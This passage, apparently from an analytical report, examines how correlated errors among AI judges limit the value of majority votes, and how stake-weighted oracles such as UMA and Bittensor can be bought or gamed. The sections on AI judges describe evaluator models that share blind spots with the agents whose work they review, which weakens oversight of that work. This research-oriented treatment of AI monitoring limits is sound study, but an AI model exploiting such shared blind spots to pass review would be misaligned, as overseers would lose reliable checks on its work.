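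In this example φ is 0.17, which limits the panel to about six effective votes. The fourteen voters in the previous section were right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% of the time on the other half, and their φ is also 0.17. Yet the majority of an unlimited panel of such voters would always be right, because more than half of them would be right on every question. Getting close to that would take thousands of voters. The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies, but it does not by itself determine how often the majority is wrong.

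*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) objects that a single figure for a panel's independence also averages over questions on which an extra vote could never have mattered. An extra vote can change the verdict only when the other votes are nearly tied, so a designer deciding whether to add a voter should ask how independent that voter is on those questions.

### Measurements on panels of AI models

In May 2026, Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied Kish's formula to nine AI judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the correct answer. φ averaged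 0.39 across the 36 pairs of judges, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Any number of similar judges would be worth at most about 2.6.

Kohli then simulated the same panel with independent errors, giving each judge its own error rates for items of low, medium and high difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and different items may be hard for language models.

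A shared "error" on this test can also be a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, so ambiguity explains some of the correlation but not most of it. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the answers are fixed, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. People weren't independent on the sentence pairs either, but Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

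Adding many more judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three tasks from the same collection and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the panel's split among the labels with the split among people, which might matter to a client if the question has no single answer. On that measure, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly drawn people. An unlimited number of similar models would add little, because the 32 already reached 94% to 96% of the projected maximum.

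Li and Hai ran the largest test of yes-or-no checking, the method closest to the shipping program. They had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers: factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. They had altered 157 of the programs to fail their official tests. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. Between open-weight models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

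Correlations vary widely around those averages, from about 0.24 to 0.85 for most pairs. At p = 0.8, a majority vote with unlimited voters would still have between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error. Predicting how a particular panel will do therefore requires measuring its own correlations rather than relying on an average. Li and Hai fitted their model on half the items and used it to predict panels' losses on the other half. The model explained 97% of the variation in loss when they used measured correlations, compared with 84% when they assumed independence.

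Correlation between voters' mistakes mattered less in choosing an approval threshold than the losses from the two errors. Choosing the threshold based on those losses, while still assuming independence, cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on Li and Hai's scale. Accounting for correlation cut it further to 50.77. A designer with little time should therefore start with the losses from each error, as the previous section did.

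Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 all scored above 85%. The rest scored between 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 58% (Command R). A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would have scored about 98%.

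Some of the shared mistakes came from the test. Two of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include, another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, and one had a contradiction in its answer options. Errors in an answer key also look like perfectly correlated errors by the voters, and their share of the remaining mistakes grows as models improve.

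### Where the shared errors come from

Asking one model several times produces almost no new information. Li and Hai sampled each model three times with some randomness in its answers, and the median latent correlation between the samples was 1.00. Taking the majority of three samples lowered the loss by only 0.001. Kohli tried rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the answers more random, but with each change the nine-judge panel was still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. The figure fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step before answering.

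Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors much more in some studies than in others. On Turkmen and colleagues' medical questions, latent correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, found an average φ of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most similar pairs in that study all combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on bad items after controlling for capability and subject. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found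 that family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors of ten open-weight judges.

Choosing models from different companies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how correlated their errors are. It may lower the correlation, but in all these panels, models from different families still erred together far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

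Capability seems to matter at least as much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer, using 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on 14,042. This happened 42% of the time in the larger group, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% of the time in the smaller group, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In the smaller group, sharing a company added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5.

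Unlike φ, this measure ignores how often two models err on the same question and considers only which answers they choose when they do. On a yes-or-no question it would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer. With several options it matters in its own right, because the right answer can still get the most votes if the mistakes are spread across the wrong options. The Colombian mistakes were concentrated, with an average of 87% of the models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option. Earlier, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a test of over 12,000 that all 37 models missed. Each had nine wrong options, and on seven of these questions at least 36 of the models picked the same wrong option.

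In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues built a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will often agree for that reason alone. The measure compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend.

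A voter may also tend to make the same mistakes as whoever produced the work it is judging. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by using its own answers as the key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If an AI agent wrote the shipping program and overlooked customs borders, a reviewer built on a similar model is more likely than an independent one to overlook them too.

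### What a unanimous vote is worth

The nine-judge panel was unanimous in 319 of its 1,000 verdicts, and 90.9% of these were right. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. The actual odds of a unanimous verdict being right were about 10 to 1, which is roughly what agreement among three independent judges, each as accurate as those on the panel, would give on a yes-or-no question. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than divided ones, of which only 63.1% were right.

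*Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that its ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones and applies this figure to unanimous votes too. The figure is an average over all votes, so it is at best a rough guide to unanimous ones. The paper also tested how treating votes as independent distorts research that uses AI judges to compare responses. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of responses, pooling all the judges' votes gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, while counting each pair only once did so 52% of the time.

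Agreement can even be evidence against an answer if voters share blind spots that affect only bad work. Suppose 15 reviewers each approve a good program with probability 0.8, independently of the others. One faulty program in ten has a fault that no reviewer can see, so all 15 approve it. Each reviewer independently approves any other faulty program with probability 0.2. Good programs then get 15 approvals only 3.5% of the time, because at least one reviewer usually rejects them by mistake, while faulty programs get 15 approvals 10% of the time. If good and faulty programs are equally common, a program with 15 approvals is probably faulty, while one with 12 is almost certainly good.

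Li and Hai prove that this reversal can occur in their model when errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. But the averages they measured, 0.58 and 0.60, are nearly equal, and Kohli's unanimous verdicts were more reliable than the divided ones, so agreement should not count as a warning sign by default. Because the danger depends on the kind of mistake, *JuryProbe* (2026) concentrates on false factual claims that a whole panel accepts instead of averaging over all errors.

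### When a panel beats its members

Manrique and colleagues conclude from their vote that polling several models doesn't help, and Kohli stresses that the nine-judge panel did no better than its best member. The panel beat Qwen3-32B by only 0.2 points on the first set of sentence pairs and lost to the best judge by 6.5 points on a second set. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

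Beating the best member is harder than beating the average one, though. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, 4.5 points below their majority. In the Colombian test, the majority beat the models' average of 74.6% by almost ten points and outscored 11 of the 15 models. Kohli points out that *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024), an influential argument for panels, compares them with the average judge, so its results are compatible with Kohli's.

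The relevant comparison depends on what the client knows. To find the best judge, the client needs questions with known answers, and the judge who is best at one kind of question may not be best at another. A client who has such questions may do better to hire the best judge alone. Without them, the client has little basis for choosing a judge, so a panel is a sensible precaution even if it is worth only two votes.

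Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. This overstates the result because, with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

The panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, even though their votes were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel with a low effective number of votes can therefore still beat its best member, provided that the members are of similar quality and the errors they don't share fall on different items.

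Careful selection can produce such a gain, but so far only a small one. From a pool of 12 models that included GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Turkmen and colleagues repeatedly added the model that contributed the most new information about the answer. Their best panel of five came from four companies and got 16.3% of medical questions wrong, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 17% for GPT-5-chat alone. The method needed labelled answers to most of the questions to choose the panel and learn how to interpret its votes.

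Li and colleagues found that panels of the most accurate models contain too many near-duplicates. In panels of five and seven, replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more varied. The models removed ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested every panel of three drawn from its five best small judges, all from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families. Voting added 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%, less than the statistical uncertainty. If three judges with 89% accuracy had made errors independently, voting would have raised accuracy to 97%.

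The shared test report suggests another remedy, which is to give voters different evidence. If each reviewer worked from a separate report, and the reports misled independently, a majority of eleven would be right 96% of the time instead of 89%, and accuracy would no longer be capped at 90%, even though the individual reviewers would be no better than before. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) offers a possible example. It describes a system that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide from recordings of council meetings whether each speaker was an official or a member of the public, by majority vote of three classifiers designed to complement one another. The system was 87.7% accurate and did better than a single pass through the audio. Part of the improvement came from other steps, such as using neighbouring speakers as context and refining earlier answers,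 so the result does not isolate the effect of the vote.

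## Weighting votes by stake, and the price of buying the verdict

One vote per reviewer is safe only if somebody has checked that each vote comes from a different party. Where nobody can check that, a system can weight votes by stake instead, so that extra accounts add no voting power.

Weighting votes by tokens puts a price on the verdict, because anyone who wants more votes has to buy them. It also lets the mechanism punish voters who misbehave by taking their tokens. But it doesn't measure competence. Under the log-odds rule for accuracy weights, a voter must be right 98% of the time to deserve ten times the weight of a colleague who is right 60% of the time. Stake weighting gives that weight to anyone with ten times the colleague's tokens, however accurate they are.

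### How many voters a token vote has

Let w_i be voter i's share of all the votes, so that the shares add up to 1. If the voters err independently and each is right with probability p, the share of votes for the right answer has variance p(1 − p) × Σw_i². Comparing this with a panel of equal voters, as before, gives the effective number of votes under unequal weights:

n_eff = 1/Σw_i².

Suppose one wallet holds 25% of the votes and 75 wallets hold 1% each. The big wallet adds 0.0625 to the sum of squared vote shares and the small ones together add 0.0075, so n_eff is 1/0.07, or about 14.

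This panel is less accurate than even 14 equal voters would be. If every holder is right 60% of the time, 76 equal voters reach the right verdict about 96% of the time and 14 equal voters about 77%, but this panel does so only 64% of the time. The big wallet is wrong 40% of the time, and when it is, at least 51 of the 75 small holders must be right to outvote it.

Correlated errors lower the number further. If every pair of voters has the same correlation φ, the formula becomes

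n_eff = 1/(φ + (1 − φ)Σw_i²).

With φ at 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine AI judges, the 76 wallets are worth 2.3 votes.

The same panel shows why a large holder who wants only a correct verdict may have reason not to vote honestly. Without that holder, the other 75 voters together reach the right verdict about 96% of the time, but the verdict becomes much less accurate if the holder votes sincerely with all their tokens. In the model from Gerry Tsoukalas and Brett Hemenway Falk's *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (2020), token weighting generally discourages truthful voting and makes the platform less accurate, unless users are strategic enough to correct for the way the platform combines their votes. Accuracy falls as more users simply report what they believe, and as token holdings become more unequal. In many cases, equal weights would be more accurate.

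Supporters of stake weighting often argue that big holders check more carefully because they have more to lose. Tsoukalas and Falk find that users with more tokens generally put in more effort, but they don't attribute this to the weighting rule, and the result still falls short of what a central operator could achieve. Their model is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy any actual platform loses.

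### UMA's oracle, step by step

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out in *SoK* that early prediction markets such as Truthcoin put every outcome to a vote, whereas Polymarket asks UMA's token holders to vote only when someone objects. Polymarket describes the process as follows:

1. Once the event is over, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone may dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
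3. A dispute opens a second round with a new proposal. Only a second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders.
4. The holders debate the evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. They then vote, which takes about another 48 hours.

UMA's voting system, the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM), weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter has staked. Voters have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 hours to open them, a scheme called commit-reveal. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a verdict requires at least 5 million tokens to take part and 65% of all staked tokens to vote for the same answer. Otherwise, the question rolls over to another vote, and the system deletes it after a certain number of rollovers.

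UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* explains that "incorrect or absent" voters lose stake to those who voted correctly, a penalty called slashing. As in Kleros, "incorrect" means only that the vote differed from the winning answer. UMA notes that holders who want their tokens back must wait seven days, during which the tokens earn nothing and can't be slashed. UMA's *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0*, the proposal that introduced staking and slashing, also added an emergency procedure by which administrators' proposals can bypass the vote.

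Polymarket doesn't need a vote to settle bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall within a set period, because the same prices always give the same result. It takes the prices from a feed run by Chainlink, another oracle provider.

### Yuma consensus

Bittensor, a blockchain network, uses stake-weighted voting to grade AI work. It is divided into marketplaces called subnets, each for one kind of task. Miners do the work, such as answering prompts, and validators vote by scoring it. Each validator's vote is weighted by the amount of TAO, the network's token, staked on that validator. The scores determine how much newly issued TAO each miner and validator receives.

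There is often no single correct score for a piece of AI work, so a validator who inflates a friend's score is hard to tell apart from one with unusual taste. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the network's answer, which is to cut any score that too little stake supports. If S_i is validator i's share of the stake and W_ij the score it gives miner j, the consensus score for miner j is the highest w for which

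the total S_i of all validators with W_ij ≥ w is at least κ.

κ (kappa) is normally 0.5, which makes the consensus score a median weighted by stake. The system then reduces every higher score to that level, a step called clipping.

Suppose five validators divide their scores among many miners, and give one particular miner these shares:

| Validator's stake | Score given | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|
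| 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Only 25% of the stake supports a score of 0.80, and 45% supports 0.30 or more. Support reaches 70% at 0.25, so that is the consensus. The miner's stake-weighted total falls from 0.38 to 0.24, and the two validators who scored it generously gain little from doing so.

They also lose income. A validator earns through bonds, which are claims on the rewards of the miners it scored well, and by default the system ignores the part of a score above the consensus when it calculates new bonds. Each validator has a fixed total score to distribute, so the 0.55 removed by clipping is wasted. Bittensor calls this slashing, although it reduces future rewards and not the staked tokens. Bonds also change slowly, typically with 10% weight on the newest scores and 90% on the old ones, so that validators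 profit from spotting good miners early.

Clipping lowers scores that are above the consensus but doesn't raise scores that are below it. If the validator with 30% of the stake gave this miner a zero, the consensus score would stay at 0.25, but the miner's total would drop from 0.24 to 0.18. Bittensor is right that a minority can't lower an honest miner's consensus score, but the miner can still lose some of its reward.

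Bittensor also examined how a coalition could take over gradually. In its simulations, 64 validators score a network of 512 participants. Honest validators hold 60% of the stake and give correct scores on average, while the coalition holds 40% and gives its own miners whatever scores serve it best. Rewards add to stake, so a coalition that earns more than 40% of the rewards ends up with a growing share of the votes. The honest side keeps its 60% only if honest miners do enough of the useful work:

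| What Bittensor varied | Values | Share of useful work honest miners must do |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of scores, relative to the average score | 0, 20%, 40% | 60%, 67%, 73% |
| Penalty on bonds for excess scores | none, half, full | 78%, 76%, 73% |
| Validators' share of rewards | 0, 25%, 50% | 82%, 78%, 73% |

An inflated score becomes easier to hide as honest scores vary more. Bittensor calls the worst case a "40% stake + 30% utility attack". An attacker with 40% of the stake whose miners do at least 30% of the useful work can reach a majority over time. *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, an earlier analysis by the network's developers (Luus, Steeves and colleagues, 2023), put the threshold at 40% of the stake and 25% of the work, but its consensus score was a weighted average, while the network now uses a median.

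Changing κ doesn't remove the problem. Setting it to 0.4 lets smaller coalitions manipulate rewards, and setting it to 0.6 leaves no protection once honest stake falls below 60%. These thresholds also assume that honest validators are right on average. If they err in the same direction, the attacker's task becomes easier, as in the yes-or-no votes discussed earlier.

Real stake was far more concentrated than in the simulations, which drew validators' stakes from a bell curve. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected daily records for all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control 51% of it. Their concentration index is the same Σw_i² as above. Its median among validators alone was 0.06, equivalent to 17 equal voters, and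 in the most concentrated subnet it was 0.47, equivalent to two.

Lui and Sun also compared stake with performance. Miners' stake was almost uncorrelated with the trust scores that validators gave them, though it correlated with their earnings at 0.5 to 0.8. Among validators, stake and performance correlated at about 0.45 to 0.65. But "performance" here means agreement with a consensus that the validators with the most stake help to set, so this is poor evidence that big validators judge better. The data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

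### What corruption must cost

Whether anyone would buy a verdict depends on what it costs and what it brings in. Let K be the value of the stake that controls the vote, λ the fraction of that value the attacker loses afterwards, and G the gain from the false verdict. Corruption doesn't pay as long as

λK > G.

In a prediction market, G can be large compared with what the attacker puts in. When the true outcome is clear, shares in the opposite outcome trade for almost nothing. An attacker who buys a million of them at 5 cents pays $50,000 and collects $1 million if the vote goes the wrong way. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the potential gain from a market's open interest, the value of the positions outstanding. Trading volume, which news reports usually give, overstates the potential gain because the same share can change hands many times.

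In an older page of UMA's documentation, the condition is that 51% of the tokens must cost more than the profit from corruption. But an attacker can recover some of that money by selling the tokens after the vote, and someone who already holds the tokens doesn't need to buy any. The inequality protects the system only if λ is close to 1, meaning that the tokens become nearly worthless after the attack.

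Slashing can't bring λ near 1 when the vote is final, because an attacker who controls the verdict is on the winning side. The mechanism then takes stake from the honest minority and gives the attacker a share. The remaining deterrent is that a scandal might lower the token's price. Liu and colleagues object that such a fall is unrelated to what an attacker gains from any particular market, and that it compensates nobody who lost money. An attacker may also be able to bet against the token. The design Liu and colleagues propose requires K to be at least G, and it makes λ equal to 1 by letting a second-tier review take the stake of voters who backed a false outcome.

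A low token price weakens whatever deterrent is left. Barron's (2026) reported in May that UMA traded at about $0.51, down 98% from its February 2021 peak of $33.77, giving it a total market value of roughly $46 million. If 20 million tokens are staked, an attacker needs 13 million to reach 65%, worth $6.6 million at the May price and $439 million at the peak. If the scandal cuts the price by 30%, the attacker loses about $2 million. The profit on a little over two million losing shares bought at 5 cents each would cover that. This calculation leaves out the cost of pushing up the price while buying 13 million tokens, which could be considerable, and any gains from other markets. The same tokens vote on every dispute open at the time, so K has to exceed the combined gain from all of them.

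Low turnout can also lower K. In a plain majority vote where only 20% of tokens vote honestly, a bloc with slightly more than 20% wins. UMA's quorum of 5 million tokens gives little protection because, according to Polymarket Guide, a user guide, it stays fixed while the total stake grows. The 65% test gives more protection because it counts all staked tokens, including those of absentees, so low turnout leads to a repeat of the vote rather than a win for a small bloc. However, the test also lets anyone with more than 35% of the stake block every verdict.

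Slashing still matters for voters who can't control the outcome alone, but the penalty is often small compared with what they have bet on it. If the penalty is 1%, a holder with $50,000 in tokens and a $5,000 bet on the false answer risks $500 by voting for that answer to protect the bet. A larger penalty would make such votes riskier, but it would also take more from honest voters who end up in the minority.

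Paying people to check the evidence seems to be the cheaper half of the problem. Liu and colleagues simulated their design on past Polymarket disputes and UMA votes. For 99% of the markets the design accepted, the total reward that attracted enough stake was at most about $20 when checking was cheap, about $120 in the baseline, and under $500 when checking was expensive. These figures are low partly because the design refuses markets that too little stake would back.

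### Disputed markets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a practical test of the condition, because its token holders vote on questions they may have bet on. The cases are disputes over either the facts or the wording of the market.

The Ukrainian mineral deal market of March 2025, described in the first section, is the clearest case of a verdict against plain fact. Someone proposed "Yes" too early, someone else challenged it, and the vote upheld "Yes". Traders claimed at the time that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, from three accounts. Even if so, the holder couldn't have decided the vote alone. Under the 65% test, voters with at least another 40% of the stake must also have chosen "Yes". They may have bet on it, misread the rules or expected it to win. Polymarket called the situation unprecedented but refused refunds.

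Most of the other well-known disputes concern wording. In a 2025 market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit, but the token holders settled on "No". Everybody had seen the same photographs, but they disagreed about what counts as a suit.

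The largest such dispute came in June 2026, over a market on a permanent peace deal between the US and Iran. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that the two countries had announced an interim agreement, while the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The market closed as "Yes", with almost $480 million in bets, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе*. Traders who lost planned to go to court. They point out that the memorandum committed both sides to 60 days of talks on a final agreement, and that the official signing on 17 June came after the deadline of one of the main markets. Their argument has some merit, but a memorandum on ending hostilities did exist, so this is a weaker example of a false verdict than the mineral deal.

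One of the losing traders calculated that seven holders had more than half the votes in a dispute with 565 voters. If m wallets hold at least half the votes, they add at least 1/(4m) to Σw_i², so the effective number of votes, n_eff, can't exceed 4m, which is 28 here. The trader had an interest in the result, but Dina gave a similar figure while the dispute was still open: nine holders controlled half the voting power.

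In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal analysed a year of Polymarket and blockchain data and found the same pattern in most disputes. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes, so each of these disputes had at most 40 effective votes. Ten wallets with just over half the stake can block a verdict under the 65% test, but they can't pass one by themselves.

The newspaper also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, which UMA's rules allow. NEWSru.co.il reported that at least three wallets that had bet on "Yes" in the Iran dispute also voted "Yes". These voters had a conflict of interest, but they may still have voted for the right answer. The Journal's article doesn't estimate how many verdicts would have changed if voters with bets had abstained.

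James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote and that the system spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to a single decision maker. The 0.2% figure is a fair point about how often the vote matters, but the claim about spreading authority is harder to accept given the concentration figures.

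UMA.rocks, a service that pools holders' tokens and accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes, removed a voter known as Scout from its voting committee over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He acknowledged betting on disputes that he voted on, and defended this by arguing that voters without bets spend "five minutes max" on research. That may well be true, given how little a careful vote pays. But a bet rewards research only until the trader has chosen a side. After that, the trader profits if that side wins, whether or not it is right.

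A lopsided result doesn't settle whether a vote was fair. In April 2026, Garrick Wilhelm, a new trader from British Columbia, bet $567 that there would be no ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the tokens went to the view that it covered Hezbollah. That margin could mean that his reading of the truce was poor, or that voters followed the large holders to avoid a penalty.

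Disputes over wording also limit what the jury theorem can guarantee. If a market's rules can reasonably be read two ways, there may be no correct answer for voters to find, and a larger or less concentrated panel would only show which reading is more popular. Biased voting is hardest to detect in these cases, because either answer is defensible. However, Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their data arose simply because someone had proposed an outcome before the market's specified resolution time.

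### What Polymarket has changed

In August 2025, UMA's holders approved an update that lets only users on an approved list propose outcomes for Polymarket, as reported in The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Polymarket still tells users in its documentation that anyone can propose. The list should reduce premature proposals like the one that started the mineral dispute, but it doesn't affect who votes once a proposal has been challenged twice.

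By May 2026 there had been more than 1,150 disputes that year, more than in all of 2025, according to figures the Journal took from Betmoar, a trading service for Polymarket users. Trading also grew over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that the proposals got worse. Polymarket clarifies unclear contracts and has on rare occasions overruled UMA. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details.

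In October 2026 Polymarket began testing a new version of its contracts, with a tentative date of 2 November for switching new markets to it. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes a component that can take results from UMA, Chainlink and other sources. More markets could then settle from data feeds, which would help where the question is about a price or a score. Someone would still need to interpret questions about what counts as permanent peace, and UMA remains one of the options.

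The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* mentions an expectation that a new token could replace UMA's in resolving disputes. If the new token were worth much more, controlling a vote would cost more. But people could still buy votes, and if the token were popular with Polymarket's traders, people with bets on the outcome would probably hold even more of them. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, decides every outcome itself instead of using a token vote, so its customers have to trust the company.

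## Paying voters to agree with the majority

Kleros and UMA pay voters for matching the winning answer, so a reviewer of the shipping program who wants the reward has to predict what the other reviewers will say. Her own tests help her earn it only by helping her predict their answers.

### The Schelling game

In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin designed an early system of this kind to report the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Users report the price by commit-reveal, and the system sorts the revealed prices and rewards everyone whose report falls in the middle half. Buterin compares this to police questioning suspects in separate rooms, where those who tell the truth match one another easily, while liars have to come up with the same lie. He also proposed the method for computations that take a lot of computing to verify. Several parties would repeat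 the work, and those who reported the most common result would earn the reward.

For a yes-or-no question, Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, writes the payments as a game. A voter who sides with the majority gets a reward P, and a voter in the minority gets nothing:

| | You vote for the truth | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | P | 0 |
| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

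If everyone votes for the truth, no voter gains by switching alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Everyone voting for the false answer is also a Nash equilibrium and pays voters just as much, so the truth wins only if voters expect it to. Rahman and colleagues liken such votes to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which, as John Maynard Keynes described it, newspaper readers win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

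A large voter can shift these expectations. In his 2014 proposal, Buterin warned that somebody with 49% of the votes could announce a false answer in advance, and that others might follow for fear of ending up in the minority. According to Rahman and colleagues, UMA's five largest wallets control 45.6% of the votes. If they all announced the same answer, they would need about 8% of the remaining votes for a simple majority and about 36% to reach UMA's 65% threshold.

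When the answer is a number, voters can also cheat a little at a time. A voter who profits from a higher ether price can report a slightly inflated price and still land in the middle half of reports, and others who expect this will raise their own reports to stay there too. Buterin suggests defining the price precisely, such as the last asking price on a named exchange at a set minute, or rounding it to two significant digits.

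Truthful voting may not even be an equilibrium. Suppose 5% of programs are faulty and each of five reviewers is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who finds a fault should still think the program 83% likely to be good, because false alarms are more common than faulty programs. If the others report honestly, she ends up in the majority 84% of the time by voting "correct" and only 32% of the time by reporting the fault. The payment discourages her from reporting the rare faults that the client hired reviewers to find.

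### Voters who don't check, and voters who copy

Checking costs money, and the better the programmers behave, the less a check is worth. Suppose the reward is $10, the penalty for being in the minority is $100, and testing a program costs a reviewer $6 in time or computing. The other reviewers check carefully and never err. A reviewer who also checks nets $4 on each program. One who approves everything without looking earns $10 on each good program and loses $100 on each faulty one. If q is the share of programs that are faulty, checking pays better only when

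q > 6/(10 + 100),

or about 5.5%. If the threat of a check deters programmers until fewer programs than that are faulty, reviewers do better to stop checking, and then bad work can pass again.

This is known as the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a general version of it. Suppose verifiers can report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking has any cost. Then no payment rule can create an equilibrium in which workers are always honest and verifiers always check. If workers are always honest, every check ends in "success", so a verifier can report success without checking and save the cost. Zhao and colleagues note that opML, a protocol for verifying AI computations on a blockchain, instead reaches an equilibrium in which a constant share of workers cheat.

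A common remedy is to plant errors, often called flags, for verifiers to find. If the platform deliberately breaks one program in ten, checking pays again in the example above, even when every programmer is honest. Somebody has to know where the planted errors are and keep their locations secret until the vote is over.

When votes are public, a lazy voter can copy instead of guessing. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large validators, the participants who score AI work on that network, waited for the others' scores, calculated the stake-weighted median and submitted it as their own. In the previous section's example, the consensus score for one miner was 0.25. Honest validators who gave it 0.20 or 0.30 were slightly off, while a copier would match the consensus exactly. Copiers therefore earned more per token than any single honest validator, and they avoided the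 work of checking. Opentensor, Bittensor's developer, explains the incentive in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). Under simplifying assumptions, a validator's income from a round rises with each score it gives until clipping sets in at the consensus.

Commit-reveal deprives copiers of fresh scores. Bittensor encrypts the scores for a set number of rounds, so copiers have only old ones to work from. The proof in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* imagines that the correct scores switch at random between two equally likely sets. Last round's scores are then wrong half the time, and copying loses to honest work if a check costs less than half of what a validator loses by submitting the wrong set. The same argument works for any rate of change. If c is the cost of checking, L is the income lost by submitting outdated scores, and r is the probability that the correct scores have changed, copying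 is unprofitable when

c < r × L.

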